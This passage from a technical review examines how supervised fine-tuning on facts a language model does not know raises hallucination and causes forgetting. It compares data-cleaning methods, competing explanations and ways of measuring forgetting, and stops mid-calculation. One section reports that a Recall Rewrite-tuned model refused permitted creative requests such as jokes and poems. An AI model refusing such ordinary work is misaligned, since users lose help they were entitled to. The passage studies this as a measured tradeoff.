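Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found the effect while trying to make a model more accurate. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, and its FActScore was 55.4 with a search tool and 39.1 without one. They then tuned one copy of the model on the more accurate biographies, written with the tool, and another on biographies written without it. The first copy scored 35.7 and the second 37.9.

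A gap of two points on 183 test biographies is weak evidence. The gap was far larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. Training the model to prefer the search-assisted biographies to its own lowered the score to 23.5, while training it to prefer the more accurate of its own attempts raised the score to 41.6.

Human-written data had a similar effect on the 70-billion-parameter version. The base model, prompted with five examples, scored 53.1 on biographies, and tuning on 3,200 Open Assistant responses lowered the score to 44.7. The number of correct facts per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but the number of errors nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. The human responses taught the model to write more, and most of what it added was wrong. This fits the conjecture about unknown facts, though a model could also learn to write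 at length from responses whose facts it already knew.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the claims more directly by removing the unfamiliar ones and leaving the prompts unchanged. Their main dataset, LFRQA, has long human-written answers to questions in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. They trained on 10%, 40%, 70% or all of it for three epochs each time. The table shows the share of true claims in biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B.

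| Share of LFRQA used | Original responses | Unfamiliar claims removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 56.5% | 59.7% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 65.5% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 50.2% | 70.5% |

Adding more data made the model less truthful when the responses were the originals and more truthful when they had been cleaned. This is the clearest sign in real instruction data that the content of the added examples matters more than their number, but it comes from one model and one dataset. When Wu and colleagues added LIMA to the mixture, the cleaned versions stayed between 61% and 64% at every size. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, did not get worse with more of the original data. The number of training steps also grew with the dataset, so the runs don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

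Cleaning had a more consistent benefit, raising truthfulness in all 32 comparisons across both models, both data mixtures, four sizes and two benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which answers were more informative, regardless of whether they were true. By that measure, cleaning made the Llama model less informative in every comparison but made Qwen more informative in 11 of 16.

### Ways to keep tuning data within what the model knows

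Becker and colleagues call these methods knowledge-aligned SFT, meaning fine-tuning on responses limited to claims the base model already knows. Researchers cannot read a model's knowledge directly from its weights, so each method needs a proxy for that knowledge.

FLAME first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts ("Please give me a brief history of coffee") or not ("Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon"). It keeps the human responses to the non-factual prompts. For the factual ones, it shows the base model five similar solved examples and uses the response the model generates, on the theory that this response won't contain facts that are new to the model, though it can still contain false claims.

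Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduced, fixes that weakness. The base model drafts a response and then expands it, a fact-checker compares each claim with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini writes a new response from the claims that pass.

UNITcut, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts from the human response and removes claims on which the base model has low confidence. At each token of a claim, it compares the alternatives that would keep the meaning with those that would contradict it:

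uncertainty of a claim = 1 − the product, over its tokens, of P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)].

Suppose the claim is that Paris has 2 million people, and the model's probabilities for the number are 0.45 for "2", 0.15 for "two", 0.20 for "3" and 0.10 for "10". The first two match the claim, so the ratio is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. If the model is sure of every other token, the claim's uncertainty is about 0.33. Wu and colleagues then cut the most uncertain quarter of all the claims in the dataset. They acknowledge that this fraction is arbitrary, and it is the same however much the model knows. They also proposed a variant, UNITref, that keeps the whole response and appends a list of the claims the model is unsure about.

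Recall Rewrite, the other method from Becker and colleagues, queries the base model much as SliCK does, but about every claim in a long response.

1. GPT-5 mini splits the human response into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge. These always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini writes five differently worded questions that should elicit the claim without giving it away.
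3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini labels each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew an entailing answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini edits the unknown claims out of the response, changing as little else as possible. If too little is left, the response becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

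Step 6 removes the 85% figure for dark matter, although it is true. In another example, a user quotes some lyrics and asks for the song. The human response correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model attributes the lines to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten answers, so the training response becomes a refusal.

The procedure makes mistakes. The base model never contradicted almost a fifth of the removed claims. One of these was a definition of "large language model", removed because the model's answers kept leaving out the word "large". Seven of the rewriter's 302 refusals replaced responses from which no claim had been removed. One of those responses was a simple deduction about whether a person who has eaten no food today has eaten any pizza.

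Filtering can also remove whole examples. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) introduced NOVA, which trains only on the 5 to 15% of instruction examples that best fit what the model knows. Llama 3 models tuned this way hallucinated less than models tuned on examples selected for quality. This method is much less precise than editing claims, and it changes the amount of training data and its familiarity at the same time.

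### Changing only the share of known claims

Methods that rewrite responses change their length, style and source as well as their facts. To isolate the effect of the facts, Becker and colleagues built three versions of the same tuning set for Qwen 3 4B. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Among claims that require stored knowledge, the 100% version kept only known ones, the 50% version had equal numbers of known and unknown ones, and the 0% version had only unknown ones.

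| Known claims in training | Biography claims supported | Biography refusals (of 500) | WildHalu claims supported | WildHalu refusals (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

Unknown claims therefore do harm in real instruction data too, though this is one small model and one dataset. Oddly, the 50% and 0% versions give nearly the same result. If the harm grew in proportion to the share of unknown claims, as the regression by Gekhman and colleagues would suggest, the result for the 50% version should have been near 45%.

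One likely reason for the flat result is how the versions were made. Suppose a response has nine known claims and three unknown ones. The 100% version keeps the nine known claims, the 50% version keeps three of each, which is the largest balanced set, and the 0% version keeps the three unknown claims. The 50% and 0% versions therefore contain the same number of unknown claims and differ only in the three known ones. Most responses have more known claims than unknown, so the same will hold for most of the data. If harm depends on how many unknown claims the model has to reproduce, we would expect a flat result. This effect could not have appeared in the fixed-size sets of Gekhman and colleagues.

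The refusals suggest a second reason, compatible with the first. All three versions contained the same 302 refusals, but only the model trained on known claims made much use of them. In its training data, the answers state things the model can recall, while the refusals tend to concern things it can't. Adding unknown claims to the answers removes that pattern, and may do so even when they make up less than half of all claims.

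The harm may appear when far fewer than half of the claims are unknown. Training on the ordinary Open Assistant data, where 79% of the relevant claims are known, gave a supported share of 36.0% on biographies, lower than the versions with 50% or 0% known claims. The comparison is loose because the ordinary set has more examples and no added refusals. Still, it suggests that most of the harm appears as the share of known claims falls from 100% to 80%, a range in which Becker and colleagues ran no controlled test.

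### How the methods compare

Becker and colleagues also tuned Qwen 3 4B on each method's version of the full Open Assistant set, with the same training settings. The false-claim counts below are calculated from the number of true claims and the share of claims that were supported, and are rounded.

| Tuning data | Biography refusals (of 500) | True claims | False claims | Biography claims supported | WildHalu claims supported |
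| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT, which contradicts the original result. Lin and colleagues had reported that it raised the biography score of Llama 2 70B from 44.7 to 49.5, cutting errors per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 with almost no change in correct facts. The two groups used different fact-checkers, but model size seems the more important difference. A base model with 4 billion parameters makes more mistakes than one with 70 billion, and FLAME trains the model to repeat its own mistakes. Evidence Rewrite, which deletes the unsupported claims first, did better than ordinary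 SFT, which supports this explanation. But part of its gain came from having the model expand its draft, and without that step it reached only 37.8% on biographies.

UNITcut removed about a third of the false claims without reducing the number of true ones, and the model still answered nearly every question. Recall Rewrite has the highest supported share in the table, but it halved the number of true claims.

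### What the refusals do to the score

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, the average share of supported claims per prompt, and in their version a refusal counts as 100% supported. By this measure Recall Rewrite looks spectacular on biographies: 76.4, against 34.1 for ordinary SFT. The model refused 252 of the 500 prompts, so if m is its average on the 248 that it answered,

(252 × 100 + 248 × m) / 500 = 76.4, which gives m ≈ 52.4.

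The score is 52.4 if refusals are excluded. If they count as zero, as someone who wanted the biography might count them, it falls to 248 × 52.4 / 500 ≈ 26.0. Ordinary SFT refused only 4 times, so it scores between 33 and 34 either way. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how refusals are scored.

The supported share ignores refusals, but it still overstates Recall Rewrite's improvement, because the people that model declines to write about are mostly the hard ones to write about accurately. A fairer test uses the 248 people for whom both models wrote a biography. For these, ordinary SFT produced an average of 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, a supported share of 48.5%. Recall Rewrite produced 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56.3%. The improvement on the same people is therefore about 8 points, and the other 12 points of the gap in the table come from differences in whom the models wrote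 about.

Refusing was mostly the right choice. Ordinary SFT answered 248 of the 252 prompts that Recall Rewrite refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Only one answer, about the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly right. The refusals were less well targeted on WildHalu, where ordinary SFT had answered 8 of the 55 refused prompts well, including one on the blood thinner Lovenox with 21 correct claims and no errors.

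Much of the method's lead depends on the refusals in its training data. In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues cut the number of training refusals from 302 to 100 and kept the same rule for which claims counted as known. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of its claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. UNITcut had a higher supported share and stated far more true facts. Removing unknown claims helps by itself, but only about as much as a confidence filter that needs less compute.

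The Recall Rewrite model also refused requests that have nothing to do with facts. On IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys formatting instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals explain its entire loss on that test. Its average over four general benchmarks, which also cover coding and mathematics, was 68.9, against 69.8 for ordinary SFT, so the loss elsewhere was small. It refused 66% of questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% for ordinary SFT, but it also refused more questions that had answers.

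### What developers have published

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Gekhman and colleagues and sets the goal that training after pretraining should teach the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. Meta's developers took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, sampled its answers, and used Llama 3 as a judge to score them. From the results they built examples that encourage the model to answer questions it knows the answers to and to refuse when it is unsure. Because pretraining data is not always correct, they also collected a limited set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

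Meta's method is closer to the refusal half of Recall Rewrite than to the editing half. Meta created new examples from what the model did and didn't know, whereas the editing half removes unknown claims from existing responses. The 50% result is a reason to do both, since 302 refusals had almost no effect on biographies when the other responses still contained unknown claims.

Becker and colleagues tested a more recent model, OLMo 3 7B, on biographies, using the versions that the Allen Institute for AI released from three stages of training. After SFT, 30.7% of the model's claims were supported and it refused 9 of 500 prompts. After DPO, the figures were 45.7% and 200 refusals, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, they were 51.8% and 229. The later stages recovered much of the accuracy but, as with Recall Rewrite, the model refused many more prompts. These later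 versions still stated more true facts than the Recall Rewrite version of OLMo (4,860 for the final model, against 3,730). On WildHalu, however, the Recall Rewrite version was more accurate than the final official model, at 82.7% against 78.5%.

Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B refused to write 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, and stated more than twice as many true facts in the biographies it did write. Alibaba has not released its data mixture or the checkpoints between stages, so outsiders can't tell which part of its training produced this result.

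Cost probably doesn't keep large developers from checking their data claim by claim. Becker and colleagues paid about $44 to process the Open Assistant set, and at that rate a million examples of similar length would cost around $13,000. The harder problem is writing good probing questions for long responses that combine many facts with reasoning or code. Nearly a third of the refusals that the rewriter introduced involved code, including one that replaced a correct Python program for the Tribonacci numbers.

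## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model lose answers it used to get right, and leaving those facts out prevents most of the loss. That doesn't explain why learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County could make a model answer wrongly about some other town. Researchers have offered three explanations, which lead to different predictions.

According to the habit explanation, SFT trains the model to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer, so the model comes to rely more on guessing and less on recall. This extends Schulman and Goldberg's conjecture from questions the model could never answer to questions it could answer before fine-tuning. If the explanation is right, all unknown facts should do about the same amount of damage, because they all teach the same behaviour.

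According to the capacity explanation, a network can hold only so many facts because it has a fixed number of parameters. Once it is nearly full, new facts displace old ones. If this is right, the damage should affect stored facts of every kind and grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.

According to the interference explanation, a network represents similar subjects in similar ways, so the updates that teach it about one town disturb what it has learned about towns with similar representations. If so, the damage should be concentrated on old facts that resemble the new ones, and new facts that resemble nothing the model knows should do almost no harm, even in large numbers.

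### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a single question, "Which country is X located in?", and changed only the name X.

In one condition, Kaplan and colleagues made realistic names by splitting real place names into tokens, grouping the tokens by position (first, middle or last) and recombining them. "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", for instance, gave "Bergadena". They discarded any result that was already a real place. In the other condition, each name was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both conditions, they paired each name with a randomly chosen real country as the answer. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

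The model learned every new fact in every run, but it forgot much more of its earlier knowledge when the new facts used name-like strings than when they used identifiers. With name-like strings, accuracy on held-out facts ended 39 points below its peak at a million facts, while the loss with identifiers was between 0 and 4 points at every size.

Limited storage can't explain this difference, since a million identifiers should need as much room as a million invented towns. The result shows that the model had room for a million more facts but still lost old ones when the new names looked like real ones. It doesn't rule out a capacity limit in general, because a million one-word answers may be far from filling this model.

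The experiment also helps separate the effect of more examples from that of more update steps. A million facts take a thousand times as many steps per epoch as a thousand facts. The runs with identifiers had just as many examples, all unknown, and just as many steps, so none of these factors alone is enough to cause large losses.

The kind of answer made very little difference. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the million-fact runs with invented country names and with random country labels as the answers. With both, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers.

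They then built two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like string with tokens like those in the identifiers. To measure how much each kind of name resembled real cities, they computed the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the names and of real cities, before any tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts.

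| Names in the new facts | Average similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues measured the similarity before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have produced it. They tested only four conditions, on one small model and one question type, but the loss rises at every step, as the interference explanation predicts.

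The results don't rule out the habit explanation. Kaplan and colleagues say only that they are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account, which is about right. A habit of guessing that ignored the form of the question would have done as much damage with identifiers as with names. But a habit tied to what the names look like would also fit the accuracy figures. A model could learn to guess whenever it sees the prefix "Loc_" and still answer questions about real towns as before, whereas a name like Bergadena gives it no such cue.

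Kaplan and colleagues' measurements inside the network are better evidence for interference. They recorded the representation of each held-out place name at the 14th of 28 layers and tracked how far it moved during training, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The distance reached about 5% in the first epoch in every condition, which they attribute to learning the question format. It then stayed at about 5% with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like strings. A change in the model's willingness to guess would not need to alter how its middle layers represent these place names.

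### How one fact can push another

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a store that finds an answer by comparing the subject of the question with every subject it holds. Each subject has a key k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer has a list u. The score of answer y for subject x is

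score(y, x) = Σ_s (u_y · u_answer(s)) × (k_s · k_x),

where the sum runs over all stored subjects s, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If Milan's key had no overlap with any other, only the Milan entry would count and Italy would win easily. In practice keys do overlap, so every other stored place adds a little to the scores for Milan.

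One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

change = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h),

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns. The term in square brackets involves only the answers, and the last term is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan as well, because the two keys overlap. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece changes the memory by a similar amount, but very little of the change reaches Milan. The model forgets where Milan is once the score for Greece overtakes the score for Italy.

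The term in brackets shrinks as the model learns the new fact, because ū moves towards u_a. This may be why the fall in held-out accuracy levelled off in the earlier experiments.

The pushes from many new facts go in different directions and partly cancel, much as the steps of a random walk do. Their combined size therefore grows with a square root:

total disturbance ∝ η × √(M × mean squared overlap / d),

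where M is the number of new facts and d is the length of the keys. Take 10,000 new facts whose keys typically overlap with Milan's by 0.3, so that the mean squared overlap is 0.09. Then M × overlap² is 900, and its square root is 30. If the typical overlap is 0.03, the mean squared overlap is 0.0009, the product is 9 and the square root is 3. The disturbance is ten times smaller for the same number of facts. It would take a million of the dissimilar facts to do as much damage as 10,000 of the similar ones.

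As an invented example, suppose a new fact with an overlap of 1 would typically shift the gap between Italy and Greece by 0.05 in either direction. At an overlap of 0.3, each fact shifts the gap by 0.015, and 10,000 such shifts add up to about 0.015 × √10,000 = 1.5. Assuming the total follows a bell curve, it wipes out an Italian lead of 1 about one time in four, but a lead of 4 less than one time in 200. At an overlap of 0.03, the total shift is only about 0.15, so even the lead of 1 is safe. The effect of a small lead helps explain why facts that a model only half knows were the easiest to lose in the earlier experiments.

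The account predicts which tuning sets should do more harm, but not how many points the model would lose from each. Kaplan and colleagues call it qualitative, and some of its assumptions don't hold in their own experiment.

- The derivation keeps all the keys fixed during fine-tuning, but the measurements at layer 14 show that the keys move.
- It assumes that every new fact has a different answer, and that no new fact shares its answer with the old fact in question. In the experiment the same countries recur throughout the data. Pushes towards the same country add up instead of cancelling, so the disturbance could grow faster than the square root.

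Using the similarities in the table above directly in the formula creates a further problem. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a square root of at least √(1,000,000 × 0.45²) = 450. For 10,000 name-like strings it can't exceed √10,000 = 100, even if every overlap were 1. The formula would therefore rank the million identifiers as more harmful, but they did at most 4 points of damage, while the 10,000 names did 10.3. The account could still hold if much of the measured similarity is common to all names and plays no part in finding answers. But then its explanation of why a million identifiers do so little damage depends on a measure of overlap that nobody has yet supplied. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of four conditions at a fixed 10,000 facts, because only the order of the overlaps matters there.

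### Watching facts decay in a small model

The associative-memory account depends on new facts entering the same store as the old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for such a store in a model they trained from scratch, which let them control everything it could know. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 8 layers and about 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birthdate, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city. The biographies stated these facts in varied wordings, such as "James Frida Zhu currently works for Global Dynamics", and they tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

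They compared losses with that of a baseline model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. If there were 100 equally common employers, this baseline would give each a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6. A lower loss means a model has learned something about particular people. A higher loss on people who were not in its training data means it is overconfident. For instance, a model that put 90% on one employer at random and spread the rest evenly over the other 99 would have an average loss of about 6.8.

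The model first learned how common each answer was, and its loss then stayed flat for a long stretch before it began to learn about individuals. When it did, it also became overconfident about people it had not seen in training, naming wrong employers and birthplaces with more confidence than it should have. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had seen, so its confidence carried some information.

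Gao had argued that imitation produces miscalibration in pretraining too, and it did so here, before any fine-tuning. The associative-memory account also suggests why: a memory that retrieves by overlap returns some answer for any name, even that of a person who was not in the training data, by combining what it stored for the people with the most similar names.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within roughly a hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The loss on the old people rose to nearly what it would be with no knowledge of them, although the model could still answer some questions about them. It learned the new facts only with much longer training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to overconfidence.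 The model initially assigns high probability to wrong answers about the new people, and undoing this takes many updates, which damage the old facts.

This collapse is faster than any in the larger models. At early stopping, PaLM 2-S fine-tuned only on unknown facts could still correctly answer questions about nearly all the facts it had known best. A 44-million-parameter network trained only on biographies is a poor guide to how quickly a commercial model would forget.

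#### Replaying old facts

Replay, which mixes the old biographies into the new training data, reduced the final damage and helped the model recover what it had lost, but it did not prevent the initial fall. The loss function suggests why. Each training example pushes up the score of its own answer with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. An old fact with a probability of 0.99 pushes with a force of 0.01, while a new fact with a probability of 0.001 pushes with a force of 0.999, about a hundred times harder. Replayed facts therefore do almost nothing to counter the new ones until the new ones have already damaged them.

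Further training alone didn't cause the damage. In a separate run, Zucchet and colleagues pretrained the model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 appeared much more often than the rest. It correctly answered about half the questions about the 120,000 rarer people. Fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70% without any sudden collapse. Similarly, half-known facts made the best tuning data for PaLM 2-S.

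#### Is attention to blame?

Zucchet and colleagues considered two places where the damage might occur, a transformer's attention layers and its feed-forward layers. Attention layers control how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. Learning about new people might disturb the attention patterns that the model uses to look up a name, or it might corrupt the stored facts.

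The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues also built a tiny network without attention, taught it 8,192 random pairs of keys and answers, and then trained it on new pairs. It also forgot old pairs quickly, and replay again helped only partly. Each key was a random list of 64 numbers, and such lists have a mean squared overlap of 1/64, so training on even unrelated new keys disturbs the old pairs a little.

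Dang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their Qwen model, they measured how much attention the person's name received when the model produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24. Both attention to the name and accuracy fell as the number of unknown facts in the tuning set rose. They argue that the model then relies on the other words in the question instead of the name.

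To test whether attention causes the loss, researchers added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to what they had been before training. Accuracy improved substantially on the affected attribute and on real Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the key names fell even further than without the penalty, so the improvement there did not come from restoring attention to the names.

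Different baselines may explain part of the disagreement. Dang and colleagues compared each model with one tuned on known facts, and found that training on known facts itself increases attention to names. Some of the apparent weakening could be the absence of this increase. Zucchet and colleagues compared the model with its own state at the start of fine-tuning. Their model also kept reading biographies throughout, whereas the Qwen model had to learn to answer questions, and this change of format could plausibly alter attention. Corruption of the feed-forward memory is the better supported explanation for the loss of stored facts, because it occurs even without attention layers, but changes in attention may contribute to the loss.

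### Learning what to say when the answer is missing

None of this tells us what a tuned model does with a question it could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a precise version of the habit explanation for these questions. When a tuning example is familiar, the model can lower its loss by drawing on what it knows. When it is unfamiliar, the cheapest way to lower the loss is a good blind guess, a single distribution of responses that ignores the question:

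P_unf = the distribution P with the smallest total loss over all unfamiliar tuning examples.

For SFT, this is the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, a model that always gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of 0.69 on them, compared with 1.39 if it spreads its guesses evenly over four letters. Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model would fall back on this mix whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

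In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned with LoRA on two versions of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, while the second's moved towards 50% each for B and C.

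A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, with three versions of the tuning data.

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the response to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" responses scattered at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

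The last version is the important control. How the model handled unfamiliar questions depended on which questions were paired with refusals, not on how many refusals the data contained. This may also explain why the refusals in Becker and colleagues' training data had so little effect alongside answers containing unknown claims.

The default also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the reward determines the best blind guess. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, but it abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

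Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their idea describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. They labeled a trivia question unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong, so the model could sometimes answer some of these questions. Gekhman and colleagues used a much stricter test for unfamiliarity.

### Which errors does each explanation cover?

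The evidence for the habit explanation and for interference concerns different questions. Kang and colleagues studied hallucination in the broad sense, showing how tuning shapes the response when the model has little or nothing to recall. Their models still favoured correct answers on familiar questions, so the experiments give no reason to expect that a model with a habit of guessing would lose what it knew. Kaplan and colleagues measured such losses, or hallucination in the narrow sense, but did not test how their models responded to real places that the base model had never known.

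Both explanations can therefore be true of the same model. Suppose a tuning set teaches it the locations of thousands of unfamiliar towns. Asked about another unfamiliar town, it names a place instead of answering "I don't know", because its training examples paired unfamiliar towns with confident answers. Asked about a town it did know, it may now give the wrong answer because the new towns have similar representations. If the model only half knew the capital of Toledo District, either cause could change its answer from Punta Gorda, which is correct, to Belmopan, and accuracy alone can't show which one did.

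Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of harm to unrelated question types as support for the habit explanation, but interference could also spread this way if the names of places and organisations have partly overlapping representations. The smaller loss on the untuned question types would fit a smaller overlap.

An experiment by Dang and colleagues gives a better idea of what the spread depends on. For each of their 12 reasoning tasks, they trained on unknown facts and measured the loss on four rewritten versions of the task, which varied in how similar their wording was to the original and in whether they asked for the same thing.

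| Version tested | Tokens shared with the original | Drop in performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original task | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the meaning while keeping the wording close had little effect on the loss, but changing the wording cut it by about two thirds. A general willingness to guess should not depend so heavily on phrasing. Either the habit is tied to particular phrasings, or the damage spreads between questions with similar representations, as it does between similar names. The place-name experiment also suggests that surface similarity matters, because Bergadena was harmful due to the tokens it shares with real towns.

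The capacity explanation has the least support of the three in these experiments, but that may be due more to how few facts they involved than to how models work in general. The distinction between the other two matters in practice because a method that protects old facts while the model learns new ones, such as the self-distillation of Kaplan and colleagues, does not necessarily make the model more likely to say that it doesn't know.

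## How much pretrained knowledge and skill is lost as fine-tuning goes on?

Most of the experiments so far tested short factual answers, often with tuning sets built to contain unfamiliar facts. But base models also have skills beyond recalling facts, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and most developers tune on broad instruction data. How much knowledge and skill a model loses depends on what counts as a loss, and the usual measures can differ widely for the same model.

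### Three measures of forgetting

Many researchers compare benchmark scores before and after tuning. Others count the individual questions that the model answered correctly before tuning and incorrectly after. A third group measures drift, which is how far the model's predictions have moved from those it made before tuning, without checking whether they are correct.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions before and after fine-tuning. It gets 60 right before and 58 after. Twelve answers change from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 8 from one wrong option to another.

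| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Change in benchmark score | 2 points lost |
| Right answers that became wrong | 12 |
| The same, minus the number expected from luck | 6.4 |
| Answers that differ from before (drift) | 30 |

The correction for luck comes from Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If a is the share of right answers, then

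flips expected from luck = (1 − a before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a after).

In the example, 40 wrong answers imply about 40/3 = 13.3 lucky right ones. The tuned model is wrong 42% of the time, so about 13.3 × 0.42 = 5.6 of the lucky answers would turn wrong even if it had lost nothing. That leaves 12 − 5.6 = 6.4. The assumption is crude, because a model can also rule out two options and guess between the others.

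A similar gap appears in real models. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a set of instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On ARC, a test of school science questions, accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model gave the same answer as before to only 67.2% of the questions. Some of the other 32.8% are swaps between two wrong answers, so Kalajdzievski overstates the change by treating all of them as questions on which the model now succeeds or fails differently. Given the net loss of 2.1 points, at most about 17% of all the questions can have gone from right to wrong.

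Drift reveals changes that don't show up in a stable score, but it doesn't distinguish damage from improvement, because a model that corrected all its mistakes would also drift.

### A formula for drift

Kalajdzievski measured drift on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedic text. The forgetting score is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability that the tuned model gives to the token the untuned model predicted. Even the untuned model scores above zero, because it never gives its own predictions a probability of exactly 1.

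The starting model had already gone through Meta's instruction tuning, so it was not a base model in the sense used here. Kalajdzievski tuned it with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, on OpenOrca and separately on news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for its pretraining data. Each run had 260 update steps of 32 examples, with no example repeated. A single formula described the results after the first 50 steps:

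forgetting = s − c × [(a / P)^α + (b / N)^β]^ρ,

where P is the number of parameters trained, N is the number of update steps and the other letters are fitted constants. It is a shifted power law: the term in brackets shrinks as P or N grows, so the score climbs towards the ceiling s. For OpenOrca, after multiplying out the published constants, s = 0.986, c = 0.00347, a = 388,000, α = 0.0351, b = 23.64, β = 0.1468 and ρ = 7.6885.

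LoRA at rank 8 trains about 20 million parameters in this model, so (a / P)^α = 0.871. The formula gives the following scores.

1. After 100 steps, (23.64 / 100)^0.1468 = 0.809. The bracket is 1.680, and raising it to the power 7.6885 gives about 54.0. Forgetting is 0.986 − 0.00347 × 54.0 ≈ 0.80.
2. After 200 steps, the step term falls to 0.731 and the bracket to 1.602, which gives about 37.4. Forgetting is 0.986 − 0.00347 × 37.4 ≈ 0.86.

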